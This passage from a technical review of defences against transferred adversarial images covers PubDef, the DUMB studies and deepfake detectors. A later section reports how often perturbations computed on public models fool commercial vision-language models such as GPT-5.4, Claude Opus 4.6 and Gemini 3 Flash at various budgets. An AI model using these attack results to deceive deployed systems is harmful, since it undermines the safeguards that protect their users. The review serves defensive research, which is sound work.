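CIFAR-10 needed no swap, while CIFAR-100 and ImageNet each needed one. Those two datasets have only three sources because public ℓ₂-trained models were hard to find.

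The team ran ten steps of PGD on each source and stored four perturbed versions of every training image, each from a different random start. PubDef, like the cascade, trains on stored iterative perturbations, some of them from defended networks. It uses none from the network being trained, whereas the cascade and ensemble training both do.

If one epoch of ordinary multi-step adversarial training takes time T, PubDef takes 16T to generate the adversarial images for four sources, then 0.2T per training epoch. Fifty epochs take 26T in total, compared with 50T for multi-step training. Storing one version of each image instead of four would reduce the total to 14T. This change lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.5 points.

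### Results against 264 transfer attacks

For each dataset, the team collected 24 public models, half of them robustly trained, and ran 11 attack algorithms on each. The algorithms include PGD, momentum, random inputs and blurred gradients. The table gives accuracy under the single most damaging of these 264 attacks.

The multi-step baseline is the most robust model on RobustBench with the same architecture as the PubDef network, which is a WideResNet-34-10 for the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. TRS is a defence that combines several classifiers trained to have dissimilar gradients, and the version used here adds adversarial training.

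| Dataset | Defence | Clean | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| | multi-step baseline | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| | TRS | 86.9% | 66.7% |
| | PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| | multi-step baseline | 68.8% | 32.8% |
| | TRS | 63.9% | 39.1% |
| | PubDef | 76.2% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | none | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| | multi-step baseline | 63.0% | 36.2% |
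| | PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

PubDef beats the baseline by 18.0 to 26.8 points under attack and by 7.4 to 15.6 points on clean images. Its clean accuracy is within two points of an undefended network's on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but 5.3 points lower on CIFAR-100.

The comparison on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet may be unfair to the baseline, because the 24 source models for each dataset include one that appears to be the baseline itself. Unless the team excluded that model when testing the baseline, the worst "transfer" attack on the baseline was a white-box attack. The CIFAR-10 sources include no such duplicate, so the 19.8-point gain there is the most reliable.

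The figures are also for an attacker who uses the same source and algorithm for every image. The threat model allows more than one attempt, and an attacker who tried several of the 264 attacks on each image would succeed more often. Attacks on four sources at once were weaker than the best attack on one source, and left the CIFAR-10 network with 91.7% accuracy. In contrast, combining sources had greatly strengthened the momentum attack of 2017.

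### Sources and attacks not used in training

The CIFAR-10 network trained against only four of the 264 attacks. Its accuracy was 90.3% under the worst of these four and 88.6% under the worst of the other 260. The corresponding figures were 52.6% and 50.8% on CIFAR-100, and 70.6% and 63.0% on ImageNet. The strongest attack on the ImageNet network combined momentum with changes to the input and used an ordinary ResNet-50 as its source model.

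On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the defender had used attacks from the other public models to decide which source to swap, so those models were not entirely new to the defender. The following CIFAR-10 experiment is a harder test of the defense against new public models because it leaves a whole group of sources out of training.

| Group left out of training | Clean | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
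| None | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary | 95.4% | 83.4% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 95.3% | 80.6% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ₂ | 95.0% | 60.1% |
| Corruption training | 94.9% | 56.9% |

The most damaging attack always came from the group left out of training. Leaving out either of the last two groups lowered robustness below the 68.8% baseline. Part of the drop came from having three sources instead of four, since adding another source from a remaining group reduced it, especially for corruption training.

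The kind of source model mattered more than how many were used. Training against all 24 models raised robust accuracy by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about as much. Training against four sources drawn at random from the 24 gave an average robust accuracy of 62.9%, while training against one random source from each group gave 77.3%.

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that PubDef extends to unseen attacks because transferred perturbations lie in a small part of the permitted box. Perturbations within each of the two adversarially trained groups support this, with an average cosine similarity of 0.23 or 0.24. The average was only 0.04 within the ordinary group, so similarity does not explain why the defence extends from one ordinary source to others.

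### Differences from the 2017 method

| | Ensemble training on ImageNet, 2017 | PubDef |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed training sources | two or three undefended networks | three or four, most of them robustly trained |
| Perturbations from the network being trained | a quarter to a third of the adversarial images | none |
| Attack used in training | one step | ten-step PGD |
| Sources used in testing | three undefended holdout models | 24 public models, half of them robustly trained |
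| Transfer attacks tested | 20 | 264 |
| Claim | robustness to black-box attacks | robustness to attacks transferred from public models |

The choice of source models is probably the most important difference between PubDef and the 2017 work. In 2017, the fixed training sources and the holdout models were all undefended, although the cascade experiments soon showed that attacks from defended sources are often more effective against defended targets. PubDef includes defended sources in both training and testing. Its attacks also use momentum and input transformations, which had raised success rates against the released 2017 networks.

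The two sets of ImageNet results are not directly comparable because the 2017 tests used a budget of 16 levels, while PubDef probably used RobustBench's budgets, which are 4 levels for ImageNet and 8 for CIFAR-10. Sitawarin and colleagues did not include an ensemble-trained network in their comparison, so PubDef's separate changes (better sources, more attack steps and no perturbations from the network itself) remain untested against the original recipe.

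### When attacker and defender use different data and architectures

In PubDef's tests, the source and target models learned the same task, mostly from the same data. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) set out eight cases that differ in whether the attacker's data source, architecture and class balance (the share of training images in each class) match the defender's.

In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) applied these cases to adversarial training. They used three tasks with two classes each: bikes and motorbikes, cats and dogs, and men and women. Each task had 240 target models, one for each combination of image source (Bing or Google), three architectures, four class balances and ten training strategies.

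Adversarial images made up 20% of the training data in the nine defended strategies, and most strategies used images prepared in advance. The FGSM and PGD strategies used a budget of 51 levels, far larger than in most of the work described so far. Every test attack that needed a source model used an undefended one, so even the case the paper calls white-box, in which everything matches, tests transfer from an undefended model to a defended one.

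Adversarial training helped most against strong attacks and attacks from models with the same architecture as the target. But in 20.53% of the comparisons, the attack succeeded more often after training than before. Nearly three quarters of these failures involved attacks that had succeeded less than 20% of the time before training. The paper measures relative change, so a rise from 4% to 6% counts as a 50% deterioration, although it affects only 2% of images.

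Marchiori and colleagues associate the failures with mismatched cases in general. The largest shares came from the two cases in which both architecture and class balance differed, but those cases also contain half of all source and target pairs. Dividing the failures by the number of pairs gives approximate failure rates:

| Attacker and defender | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 11% | 25% |
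| Data source | 21% | 20% |
| Class balance | 20% | 21% |

Only architecture makes a clear difference. Assuming each strategy contributed the same number of comparisons, training on perturbations from other architectures failed about 15% of the time, compared with 27% for training on FGSM images. It also left the average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, almost unchanged on clean images. Mixing FGSM and PGD images lowered that score by 4.26% on average and still failed about 18% of the time.

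In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) ran a similar study with a budget of 9 levels on five detectors of manipulated faces, all trained on the FaceForensics++ dataset. The table gives the share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified, averaged over FGSM, PGD and an attack designed for detectors of generated images.

| Adversarial images in training | Same dataset, same architecture | Same dataset, other architecture | New dataset, same architecture | New dataset, other architecture |
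|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, own architecture | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several architectures | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FGSM, own architecture | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| All three attacks, several architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Adding perturbations from several architectures cut the error from 34.2% to 14.4% under attacks from other architectures, which supports the idea behind ensemble training. On the second dataset, Celeb-DF-V2, most strategies did not help, and FGSM images raised the error by 10 to 13 points.

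Robustness on familiar images did not extend to the second dataset. Some of the error there comes from images that the detectors would have misclassified without an attack. The experiment did not test an attacker who trains on different data, because the source models had also trained on FaceForensics++. Adversarial training did not reduce performance on clean images, and every reported strategy slightly improved it on the second dataset.

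### Transfer attacks on commercial models

Commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images, come close to the setting that PubDef assumes. Their weights are secret, but attackers can download public image models and compute perturbations on those. In the following tests, the attacker tries to make the commercial model give a particular wrong description or answer.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, reported success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested newer models and several budgets. Its average success rates on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, over 100 pairs of images, were:

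| Budget in levels | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0% |
| 8 | 28.3% |
| 16 | 60.0% |
| 32 | 80.0% |

Transferred perturbations therefore still fooled these commercial models in 2026, but rarely at 4 levels. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), which aims to protect school exercises by making AI assistants answer them wrongly, had much less success. At 16 levels, its best settings made five smaller or older GPT models give the intended wrong answer only 8.7% of the time on average. The two results do not conflict, because the attacks differed and changing the answer to a question may be harder than changing a general description of an image.

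### Is security against transfer alone enough?

The case for training only against transfer attacks depends on using other protections against other attacks. In slides for ICLR, Sitawarin and colleagues propose keeping weights secret to counter white-box attacks, detecting repeated queries or adding randomness to counter query-based attacks, and using PubDef to counter transfer attacks. They argue that a single defence designed for all three loses too much accuracy on clean inputs to be practical.

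On ImageNet, if all errors count equally, PubDef is more accurate overall than an undefended network once about 3% of inputs are transfer attacks. The multi-step baseline has lower clean accuracy and doesn't overtake the undefended network until about a third of inputs are attacks. An operator who worries more about rare but very harmful errors would weigh the two defenses differently.

The main objection to PubDef is that it fails badly if one of the other protections fails. Its accuracy drops to 0% under white-box PGD with enough steps. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can sometimes extract weights from software or devices that contain the model. The 2017 competition had already shown the effect of public weights, when the accuracy of the released ensemble-trained network fell to 1.9% under the worst attack.

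Attacks that query the target model are also a serious threat. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square Attack, which uses the target's class scores. The noise defence adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 5 levels to each query.

| Defence | Clean | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Multi-step baseline | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
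| PubDef | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| Multi-step baseline with noise | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef with noise | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

An attack with 1,000 queries almost defeats PubDef without the noise. Adding the noise makes PubDef slightly more robust than the baseline but removes more than half of its advantage on clean images. With half as much noise, PubDef has 92.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.6% after 1,000 queries, 0.9 points below the baseline with the same noise. An attacker who can make many more queries could average out the noise, as Athalye and colleagues did with other random defences. The attack that broke the cascade could use up to 180,000 queries per image.

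A well-funded attacker could also train a private source model, perhaps using the target's answers as labels. Even an attacker who only downloads models benefits whenever someone publishes a new kind of model. The CIFAR-10 network that had never trained on corruption-robust sources kept only 56.9% accuracy against attacks from them. An operator would therefore need to test the network against each new kind of public model and sometimes retrain it.

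A separate defence network could reduce that work. *MAPE* (2026) trains one on perturbations from several sources and places it in front of classifiers, which need no retraining. The network outperformed the denoiser from the winning entry of 2017 under every attack tested on two new target models. However, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that attacks transfer better between systems whose purifiers or image encoders have similar sensitivities from robustness training. An attacker could then use a public copy of one defence to create attacks on others.
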